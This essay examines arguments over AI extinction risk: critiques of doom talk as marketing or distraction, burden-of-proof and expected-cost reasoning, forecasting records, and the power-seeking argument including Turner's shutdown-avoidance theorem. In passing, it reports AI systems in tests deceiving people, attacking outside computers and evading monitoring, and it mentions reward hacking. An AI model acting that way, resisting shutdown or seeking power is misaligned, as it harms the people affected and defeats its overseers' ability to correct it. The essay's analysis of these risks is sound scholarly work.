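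AI ethics researchers worry most that stories of doom distract people from the harm AI is already doing. The linguist Emily Bender called the one-sentence statement a media stunt that made the technology look more powerful and drew attention away from "the actual harms being done, now". Hanna and Bender argue in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* that research and policy should focus on keeping people from using AI to hurt others.

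Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They conclude that speculation about uncontrollable AI gets in the way of regulating present harms. Their review supports the finding about the literature much better than the conclusion about regulation, because a gap in academic papers is weak evidence of what legislators do. They also say that Andreessen helped to bring the existential-risk agenda into the center of US policymaking, although he thinks doom is very unlikely. "Big Tech" is too broad a category for this argument if it includes both the people who spread the fear and the people who ridicule it.

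### Doom as a technopanic

Market liberals use "technopanic" to mean public fear that exceeds a new technology's dangers. The idea's main theorist is Adam Thierer, who in a 2013 law review article wrote of "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the idea to AI and lists signs of a technopanic: quasi-religious language about godlike machines, references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about what those controls would cost.

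Thierer's definition does not address whether the response is excessive. All but the last of the signs concern tone or the size of the remedy, and a true warning of a very large danger would probably have them too. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors accept that AI can pose real threats. To show that the public is panicking, they would also need to show that the threat of extinction is small. They mostly treat it as speculative and ask legislators to respond to "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". If legislators followed that rule strictly, they could not act against a type of disaster until one had occurred.

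The paper is stronger on how the fear spreads. Newsrooms have lost advertising revenue and staff, and need readers. An editor at The Guardian reported that an article on AI worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases, and a *Financial Times* column on "God-like AI" was the newspaper's most-read story on the day it appeared. Campaigners supply frightening quotations, rival outlets copy the story, and politicians come under pressure to respond. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite an example of how this can misrepresent opinion. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories of the 2023 pause letter and found that most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of, and many were far more worried about present problems.

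Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, distinguishes two ways of profiting from fear of AI. She uses "AI Panic Marketing" for companies that announce a godlike machine and then present themselves as the people to control it. Her example is a New York Times profile of Anthropic, published in July 2023 on the day the company launched Claude 2. The profile described employees obsessed with the danger, then explained the company's technique for making a better-behaved chatbot. She calls the work of campaign groups "Panic-as-a-Business" because their only product is the warning.

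She and her co-authors trace the funding of those groups. Elon Musk was the main funder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, until 2021. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin then gave it $665.8 million in digital coins. Open Philanthropy has spent nearly half a billion dollars on training people to prevent rogue AI, and in 2022 it was the main funder of the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement. This funding helps explain how the warnings became so prominent, but it explains much less about why anyone believed them, because donors who fear AI will naturally fund warnings about it. Every charity, including a cancer charity, depends on people taking its cause seriously.

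The market liberals most fear the remedies. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe proposals to track every advanced chip, cap computing power, license developers, or confine the most ambitious research to one guarded "island". They point out that companies, citizens and whole countries would resist such controls, and that enforcing them could require surveillance that is itself dangerous. They also compare AI with nuclear power, arguing that fear of the bomb spread to reactors, held back cheap energy for decades, and caused more deaths than it prevented. Regulators can certainly do great harm by overreacting, and campaigners who want to halt AI research seldom estimate the cures or income that people would lose.

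Thierer and his co-author, Taylor Barkley, have interests too. Thierer works for the R Street Institute and Barkley for the Abundance Institute, and both organizations argue for lighter regulation of technology. Their paper names the funders of the two groups behind the open letters, but not those of R Street or the Abundance Institute. They also predicted in May 2024 that the doomsaying would lose its dominance once people grew familiar with AI, as in earlier panics. By September 2026 far more people were familiar with AI, but the fear of extinction was back in the headlines. The prediction had no deadline, so it may still come true.

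### Where the two accounts collide

Both groups of critics dislike sensational journalism, and both accuse executives of advertising through fear. They agree on little else.

| | Critics on the left and in AI ethics | Market-liberal critics |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from doom | AI companies and their investors | News media, campaign groups and companies that advertise through fear |
| What it does to regulation | Weakens it, or points it at systems that don't exist yet | Makes it broader and harsher |
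| What it hides | Bias, surveillance, pollution and corporate power | The benefits of AI and the cost of restricting it |
| What should replace it | Strict rules for AI already in use | Light rules aimed at demonstrated harms |

The claim that doom talk protects companies from regulation is hard to reconcile with the claim that it threatens to regulate them out of business. One way to do so is through regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Expensive licenses and safety tests might only inconvenience OpenAI but shut down a start-up or a group of volunteers who publish their models freely. The largest companies would then form something like a cartel with the government's approval. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls this the most popular of the cynical explanations.

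If that theory is right, large companies should support strict rules based on catastrophic risk. California's SB 1047 was an early test. It would have required safety testing of the most powerful models and made their developers legally liable for certain harms. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Someone who suspects regulatory capture can answer that the companies want only rules they have written themselves, and West's observation about OpenAI's wording fits that answer. If so, the companies' support for vague future rules is suspicious, but the campaigners who demanded SB 1047 were working against the companies' interests.

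### The distraction argument in premises

The distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to AI's present harms, is common ground for nearly all these critics. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, turned the newspaper versions of it into an explicit argument:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - a. it increases hype and investment in AI;
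   - b. technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - c. AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks;
   - d. political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

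The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether discussion of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and the release of ChatGPT could easily explain both the investment and the fear. More investment in AI also doesn't necessarily mean less work on its present harms.

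Executives are prominent in the policy debate, though academics and civil society groups also take part. Swoboda and colleagues attribute this prominence to wealth and power the executives already had. They add that tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the dangers. An executive who campaigns for self-regulation may well draw attention away from present harms, but executives in other industries draw attention away from harms without mentioning extinction.

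The evidence for the other two effects is thinner. Google's chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures made by its Gemini system "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline, so it does not talk only about the future. In 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to risks, and a company that wanted to spread alarm would have little reason to do that. Politicians have also acted on present problems. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in the same year that he vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

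On this account, premise 1 fails mainly for lack of causal evidence, and parts (c) and (d) may not describe what happened. Premise 2 fails as a general rule because attention to one danger of a technology can draw attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues report that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as concern about extinction rose, and that organizations working on it continued to receive funding. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 in 2021 and $1.33 million in August 2023. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. A developer worried about bias might clean up the training data, while one worried about extinction might think this useless and spend the money elsewhere.

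Their few examples from California and Washington can't rule out that funding and interest would have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Britain's 2023 summit did concentrate on extreme risks, which they excuse by saying that international meetings naturally deal with global problems. Co-author Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute. The analysis makes a stronger case that the critics have not proved distraction than that distraction does not happen. Experiments in which people read about one kind of risk and then rate the other test this more directly.

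Lennard's complaint about timing is still partly right, because executives could use talk of doom to change the subject even if the public isn't distracted. But her own examples suggest they had little success. More than three years after the open letters, opposition to data centers was widespread and school systems were banning AI.

### What companies did

Statements are weak evidence of what people believe, so critics and defenders both appeal to conduct. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) proposed a strict test for the executives who had signed the one-sentence statement. If they really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. The executives did neither.

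The test is too strict for someone who thinks the danger is further off, or who expects competitors to continue regardless. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the question was therefore "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". His reasoning is coherent, but it would also suit a company that meant to build AI anyway, so Anthropic's decision to keep building is poor evidence either way.

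Executives' statements from before they had anything to sell are more informative. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, long before Anthropic was founded. Alexander, a well-known blogger in the rationalist community, cites this history as evidence against the theory that warnings of doom are marketing. He also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

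Most of the largest technology companies have not used AI doom as a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. Altman grew more cheerful as OpenAI prospered. In late 2023 he said that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and the only drawback he specified in a 2024 essay on the future of AI was upheaval in the job market. One cynical explanation is that he dropped the pitch once he no longer needed it. His change of tone also suggests that a successful company has reasons to reassure people, and that its public statements may understate what its leaders fear.

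The events of autumn 2026 are harder to interpret. In September Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman and Musk responded favorably. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in slowing everyone down. But Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during those days of doom talk. Share prices move for many reasons, but the fall counts somewhat against the view that the warnings were advertising.

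Resignations are hard to explain as marketing. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that the researcher whose departure from Anthropic set off the September debate insisted it was "not a marketing stunt" and said executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. People who give up a well-paid job to accuse their employer of recklessness are probably sincere, but outsiders can infer little from this about whether those who stay are sincere.

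At least one company has also given up some business. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a training run in November to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that the postponement delayed the company's next model by six weeks or more and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

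Both decisions probably cost money, and a company interested only in sales would have little reason to hold back its products. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and a company in the lead can accept a delay of a few weeks for the sake of its reputation. Outsiders would learn more about its motives from a delay long enough for a competitor to overtake it.

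## The argument that concern follows real uncertainty

A warning can be true even if it helps the company that issues it. People who defend the concern about extinction mostly argue that nobody knows how to keep control of a system far more capable than people, and that losing control could be so disastrous that even a modest chance of it matters. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, replies to a dozen or so reasons for not worrying. He says that the people who offer these reasons can't describe a satisfactory way to control even current advanced systems. He thinks that with so much at stake, they need very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about.

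### Unequal costs of error

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) explains in *Big bang, low bar* why the evidence has to be so strong. He states a rule of risk management: "The more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it needs to be" before anyone can safely ignore it. Price thinks even well-qualified people forget this rule because it has no slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and he suggests his title as one.

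Price takes from Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, the idea that the side whose mistake would do more harm should have to prove more. A heart attack patient who is sent home may die, so emergency room doctors accept many false alarms. Convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong, so the justice system makes the prosecution prove its case and lets some guilty people go free. Dismissing a real danger of extinction would be far worse than studying an imaginary one, so Price puts the heavier burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside.

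His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned his managers of a possible "catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch he and four colleagues argued for hours against going ahead. Their managers at first agreed, but overruled them after a NASA official said he was "appalled". NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

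Price also offers rules of thumb for new dangers, for which nobody has a checklist based on past accidents. Decision-makers should listen to experts as far as they can identify them. They should expect unwelcome news, and should not doubt it just because it is unwelcome. They should also expect people with something to lose to attack the experts' motives, and should ignore those attacks unless they bear on whether the advice is credible.

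Price applies these rules to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against talk of an AI doomsday, which dismissed the worries of prominent researchers such as Stuart Russell. He argues that the editors can't have had the expertise to reject Russell's view with the certainty that a danger of this size requires. He calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless", though he doesn't claim that Russell is right.

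The comparison with Challenger is weaker than the rule it illustrates. People remember Boisjoly because he was right, and they have forgotten most of the engineers whose fears did not come true. He also knew which part would fail and at what temperature. Price admits that AI researchers are much less directly connected to the danger they describe, since nobody has built such a system, and that major figures in the field disagree about it. Advice to listen to experts helps little when they disagree. Price again answers that wrongly dismissing the danger would do more harm than a false alarm, so an expert who says that AI poses no such danger has to meet a higher standard than one who says that it might.

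### The principle in numbers

The rule follows from comparing expected costs. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. The expected loss without the precaution is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. If the loss is a thousand times larger and the precaution costs the same, the probability needs to be only a thousandth as high.

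Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that US agencies that write safety rules value an American life at around $10 million. At that value, a precaution that costs $100 per person makes sense if it removes a risk of death above 1 in 100,000, and one that costs $10,000 per person makes sense if it removes a risk above 1 in 1,000. If a precaution removes only a tenth of the risk, the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same cost.

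Price uses commercial aviation to set an acceptable level of risk for AI. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, so about three serious accidents a year would mean roughly one for every ten million flights. Price treats one in ten million as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. Bengio cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction-level harm, which is 500,000 times Price's limit. Even a one-in-a-million chance, which most people would regard as no risk at all, is ten times that limit.

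The size of that gap depends partly on what each figure covers. The aviation figure is for a single flight, while the 5 percent is for everything AI may do over many years. Someone who flew every day for fifty years, or about 18,000 times, would have roughly a 1 in 550 chance of being in a serious accident. Five percent is about 27 times as high. But even the worst crash leaves nearly everyone in the world alive, while even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

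### Tiny and unknown probabilities

Price's limit is so low that it invites an objection known as Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth. Anyone who simply multiplies probabilities by stakes seems to have to hand over the wallet. By the same reasoning, anyone could block any new technology by imagining a terrible enough disaster.

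This has come close to happening. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Derek Leben recalls that opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued in 2008 to stop physicists from switching it on because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists rebutted this by pointing out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them.

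Price and Bengio reply that the estimates for AI are much too high to call tiny. Bengio adds that a person can find a 5 percent chance of extinction unacceptable without treating extinction as an infinite loss. The comparison with the collider also supports them, because physicists could give a positive reason to think its danger was negligible, and nobody has an equally good reason to think so about superintelligence. But their reply assumes that the 5 percent figure is a meaningful estimate of the risk.

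Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Like the Cosmos Institute, they point out that there are no similar past events from which to calculate the chance of extinction from AI. There is also no theory like the physics that lets astronomers estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and they vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

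Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why a good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate about rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, but the other never gives a figure below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the risk of rare disasters ten-thousandfold without anyone being able to tell from their scores.

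Price answers that NASA's engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who have to make a decision must use whatever rough estimates they can get, since doing nothing is also a decision. Bengio trusts expert estimates to some extent, as he would economists' long-range forecasts. He says the estimates alone are not enough to drive policy, and that the arguments about how a superintelligence might acquire dangerous goals matter too.

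These replies make a convincing case against ignoring the risk, because an estimate that nobody can check might be too low as well as too high. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, given so much uncertainty, they could say that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. But the replies don't make the 5 percent more reliable, and it takes a better estimate to justify halting AI research than to justify studying its dangers.

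Narayanan and Kapoor therefore hold that those who demand restrictions must justify their probabilities, because a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Price places the burden of proof on the other side, but the two views mostly concern different decisions. Price's is about whether everyone can stop thinking about a danger, and theirs is about whether a government should forbid something. Douglas's courtroom illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point, since the prosecution has to prove more because punishing the wrong person is so harmful.

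Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of possible risks and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Stronger computer security at AI companies would probably qualify. Bengio wants it to keep dangerous systems from being stolen, and it would also protect customers.

### What precaution costs

Defenders of the concern often say much less about the cost in the formula C/L than about the loss. Jones tries to estimate both. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's economic output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

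How much a country should spend also depends on whether the spending works. Jones's basic model assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent and that spending could remove half of that risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade. When he varies the assumptions, spending at least 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile in most cases, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

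Jones's result answers critics who think only longtermists could want to spend heavily on AI safety. It is a much weaker guide to how much to spend, because nobody has measured how far a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk of extinction. Jones assumes people will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A ban would also mean losing everything AI would have done for people.

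Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to estimate what people would lose if superintelligence were delayed. Bostrom did more than almost anyone to make existential risk a subject of study, but here he considers only the interests of people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may reasonably choose a dangerous operation because the disease will otherwise be fatal.

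Suppose people have forty years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would end aging and raise that to 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after the launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds forty years if x is below about 97 percent. On these assumptions, a person who wanted only to live as long as possible would accept a 90 percent chance of human extinction.

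The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only sixty years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent. The choice between launching now and never launching is also artificial. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger, waiting is often better if the initial risk is high, though usually for less than ten years. Bengio similarly argues that it may be worth curing cancer a little later to avoid a chance of everyone dying.

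The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom told readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not endorse the paper's narrow viewpoint all things considered, and that he sees it as one part of a more complicated moral view. Even so, the paper exposes a gap in the argument from stakes. A large possible loss justifies a large precaution only if the precaution does not give up something comparably large. Jones and Bostrom both multiply probabilities by the value of lives, without needing to count future generations. Jones finds a case for spending a large part of national income on safety, while Bostrom finds one for accepting a risk that would horrify most people.

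### Attention and fear

People can use Price's principle to judge when a danger is too serious to ignore, but not to decide how frightened to be. This limits its use in the dispute over doom narratives, which is largely about fear.

Aviation shows the difference. Engineers investigate failures that might occur once in ten million flights, and airlines train pilots for emergencies that most of them will never face. The industry does this so that passengers can give remote dangers little thought, and passengers' fear would not make the plane any safer. *Nature*'s editors could therefore accept everything Price says about the burden of proof and still object to frightening the public, provided they stopped dismissing the danger itself.

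Many dangers also meet a low bar for concern. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war easily meet it, and several dangers that nobody has thought of yet probably do too. The principle gives a reason to have someone working on each of them, but money and time are limited, and ranking the dangers requires the kind of estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

Defenders can reasonably reply that aviation has regulators, accident investigators and a century of experience, so passengers can leave the worrying to others. Price notes that when he was writing, no institution had the authority to judge whether advanced AI was safe to launch. He concludes that the responsibility fell more widely, including on scientific journals. A worried public may persuade a government to set up such institutions. On this view, some fear is useful for a time, as long as it leads to action.

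Spreading fear can also backfire. Critch and Krueger are AI researchers who want their field to take extinction seriously, but their paper *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists alarmism among the things that could make extinction more likely. If too many warnings turn out to be unreasonable, people may stop listening.

### Why people may fear too little

Critch and Krueger worry at least as much about the opposite mistake. They quote a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny on why people neglect extinction risks. People have trouble grasping very large losses and very small probabilities, and they are poor at judging events that have never happened. Politicians seldom plan beyond the current administration. Someone who pays to reduce the risk of extinction gets no noticeable benefit, so markets won't supply the protection. Experts may also understate a danger.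 Critch and Krueger cite research suggesting that climate scientists lower their public estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. People usually correct such mistakes after the first disaster, but they couldn't do so after human extinction.

All this is a reason to expect people to neglect extinction risks in general, though it can't show that they neglect the risk from AI. Films have made killer robots easy to imagine, which may frighten some people too much and lead others to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

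The evidence is firmer that people misjudge how quickly AI is improving. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94 percent. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

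Todd thinks part of his error came from misunderstanding growth. When a system's score rises from 2 to 4 percent, people tend to expect another two points next time. On the kind of curve AI has followed, that rise is equivalent to one from 10 to 20 percent.

The 2022 tournament also produced forecasts of AI progress that were too low. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent and domain experts 8.6 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, extending existing trends worked better than the typical participant's judgment. Participants greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not too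 cautious about technology in general.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By November, though, AI was speeding up AI research more than they had expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from an outside estimate that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

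This record weakens one of the main objections to the doom narrative. Landau-Taylor thinks prophets of doom usually go wrong when they move from "possible in principle" to "soon". On AI's abilities, the people who said "soon" have been more accurate than those who told them to calm down. Governments that need years to write laws and treaties also have less time than most forecasters led them to expect.

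The record provides much less evidence about whether capable AI will be dangerous. The chance of catastrophe by some date is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence by then, multiplied by the chance that it ends in catastrophe if they do. Suppose someone puts the first at 10 percent and the second at 4 percent, for an overall risk of 0.4 percent. If fast progress persuades them to raise the first to 50 percent, the overall risk rises fivefold to 2 percent, even though their view of how hard superintelligence would be to control hasn't changed.

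A good record on AI progress also doesn't show whom to trust about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. Superforecasters and AI experts were about equally accurate across all the settled questions, which covered climate and weapons as well as AI. This weakens the case for discounting the superforecasters' lower extinction estimates on the grounds that they also expected less AI progress.

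Forecasts of AI's effects on society have held up less well than forecasts of its abilities. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, forecast the next five years. He was right about chatbots and AI agents, but he also expected a large surge in AI propaganda and thought AI persuasion would shift people's political views. He now says the propaganda was less severe than he had feared and that he was probably wrong about persuasion. Todd likewise notes that AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. Abilities have grown faster than almost anyone predicted, but some of the expected harms have been slower to appear.

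## How far the technical evidence supports the alarm

The test reports of 2026 describe AI systems that deceived people, attacked computers outside their tests and became harder to monitor. They do not describe a system that tried to take over a country, let alone one that came close to killing everyone. To predict extinction from these reports, one also needs an argument about what far more capable systems will do. Doomers and their critics disagree first of all about whether that argument works.

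### The power-seeking argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the argument its best-known form in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Another philosopher, David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it as six claims about the years up to 2070 before criticizing it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own.
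2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A system that designs drugs and one that trades shares have different goals, but neither can achieve much once switched off, and both could do more with extra computers.

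Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people who want money rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument for doom depends on a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue something so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

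Some defend this claim by pointing to training that has already gone wrong. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when it reached a place full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad agrees that such mistakes will continue, but he sees no reason to expect them to grow into indifference to humanity's fate. Misalignment can be minor, since even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The strangest mistakes also came from very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean well. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

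### A theorem about keeping options open

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the most influential theorem in 2021. In their model an agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward, and they define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s if it acts as well as possible. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. E is an average over all the reward functions the agent might have.

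Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options tends to have more power. Suppose an agent can either enter a room with several states to move between, or shut down and stay in a single state forever. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favor the room as favor shutdown. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents will tend to avoid being shut down, and conjecture that agents will also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

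Thorstad has three objections. The first is that the theorem addresses the wrong step in the argument. It may explain why a system that already aims to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but it doesn't show that a system would have that aim. "Power" here means only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

He then replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there, which would give engineers an easy way to make AI safe. Anyone who finds this absurd presumably thinks a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. But in that case, the number of states is little evidence of whether an agent would accept being shut down.

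Thorstad's last objection seems the most damaging. In his example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If his options also included blackmailing and murdering her, most ways of shuffling his values would make him prefer a crime. But he isn't law-abiding by luck, because his values came from his upbringing, not from a shuffle. Likewise, an AI system's values come from its training, which the theorem leaves out. Experiments are needed to find out whether training instills good enough values.

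### What defenders can answer

A year before Thorstad's paper, Tarsney (2025) defended part of the argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He concluded that instrumental convergence contains "at least an element of truth", but that it may not predict much, because an observer often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. Instrumental convergence predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This partly answers the comparison with ordinary people. Most people have no chance of ruling the world, so the fact that they don't want to try is weak evidence about a system that could succeed. Such a system might still choose not to try if it cared enough about people.

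A defender can also point out that Carlsmith's fourth step says "some" systems, while Thorstad asks for proof about "a wide range" of them. One sufficiently capable system could be enough to cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. But if only some systems would seek catastrophic power, developers might avoid building them or use other systems to stop them. That makes the strongest version of the doom narrative, with its estimate above 95 percent, much harder to justify.

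Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o showed that a model could give the right moral answer when asked. The most telling reply comes from tests done after his paper appeared, in which British government researchers found that a much stronger model often gives the right answer and then does the wrong thing.

None of this proves step 4. Thorstad's criticism doesn't refute it either, since he claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish it. He thinks governments should have a stronger argument before giving the danger so much attention, but under Price's principle a danger this large may deserve attention even if it is unproved.

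### Six probabilities and their product

Carlsmith gives each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have come true, and multiplies the six probabilities. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the second person's figures are each 20 percentage points higher than the first person's, and the third person's are another 20 points higher.

| Step | First person | Second person | Third person | What the figure rests on |
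|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful agents are feasible | 55% | 75% | 95% | Increasingly observation |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 55% | 75% | 95% | Observation |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 30% | 50% | 70% | Observation of today's systems, assumption about stronger ones |
| 4. Some systems seek power | 30% | 50% | 70% | Mostly assumption |
| 5. Humanity loses all power | 20% | 40% | 60% | Assumption |
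| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 55% | 75% | 95% | Partly a judgment of value |
| Product | 0.3% | 4.2% | 25% | |

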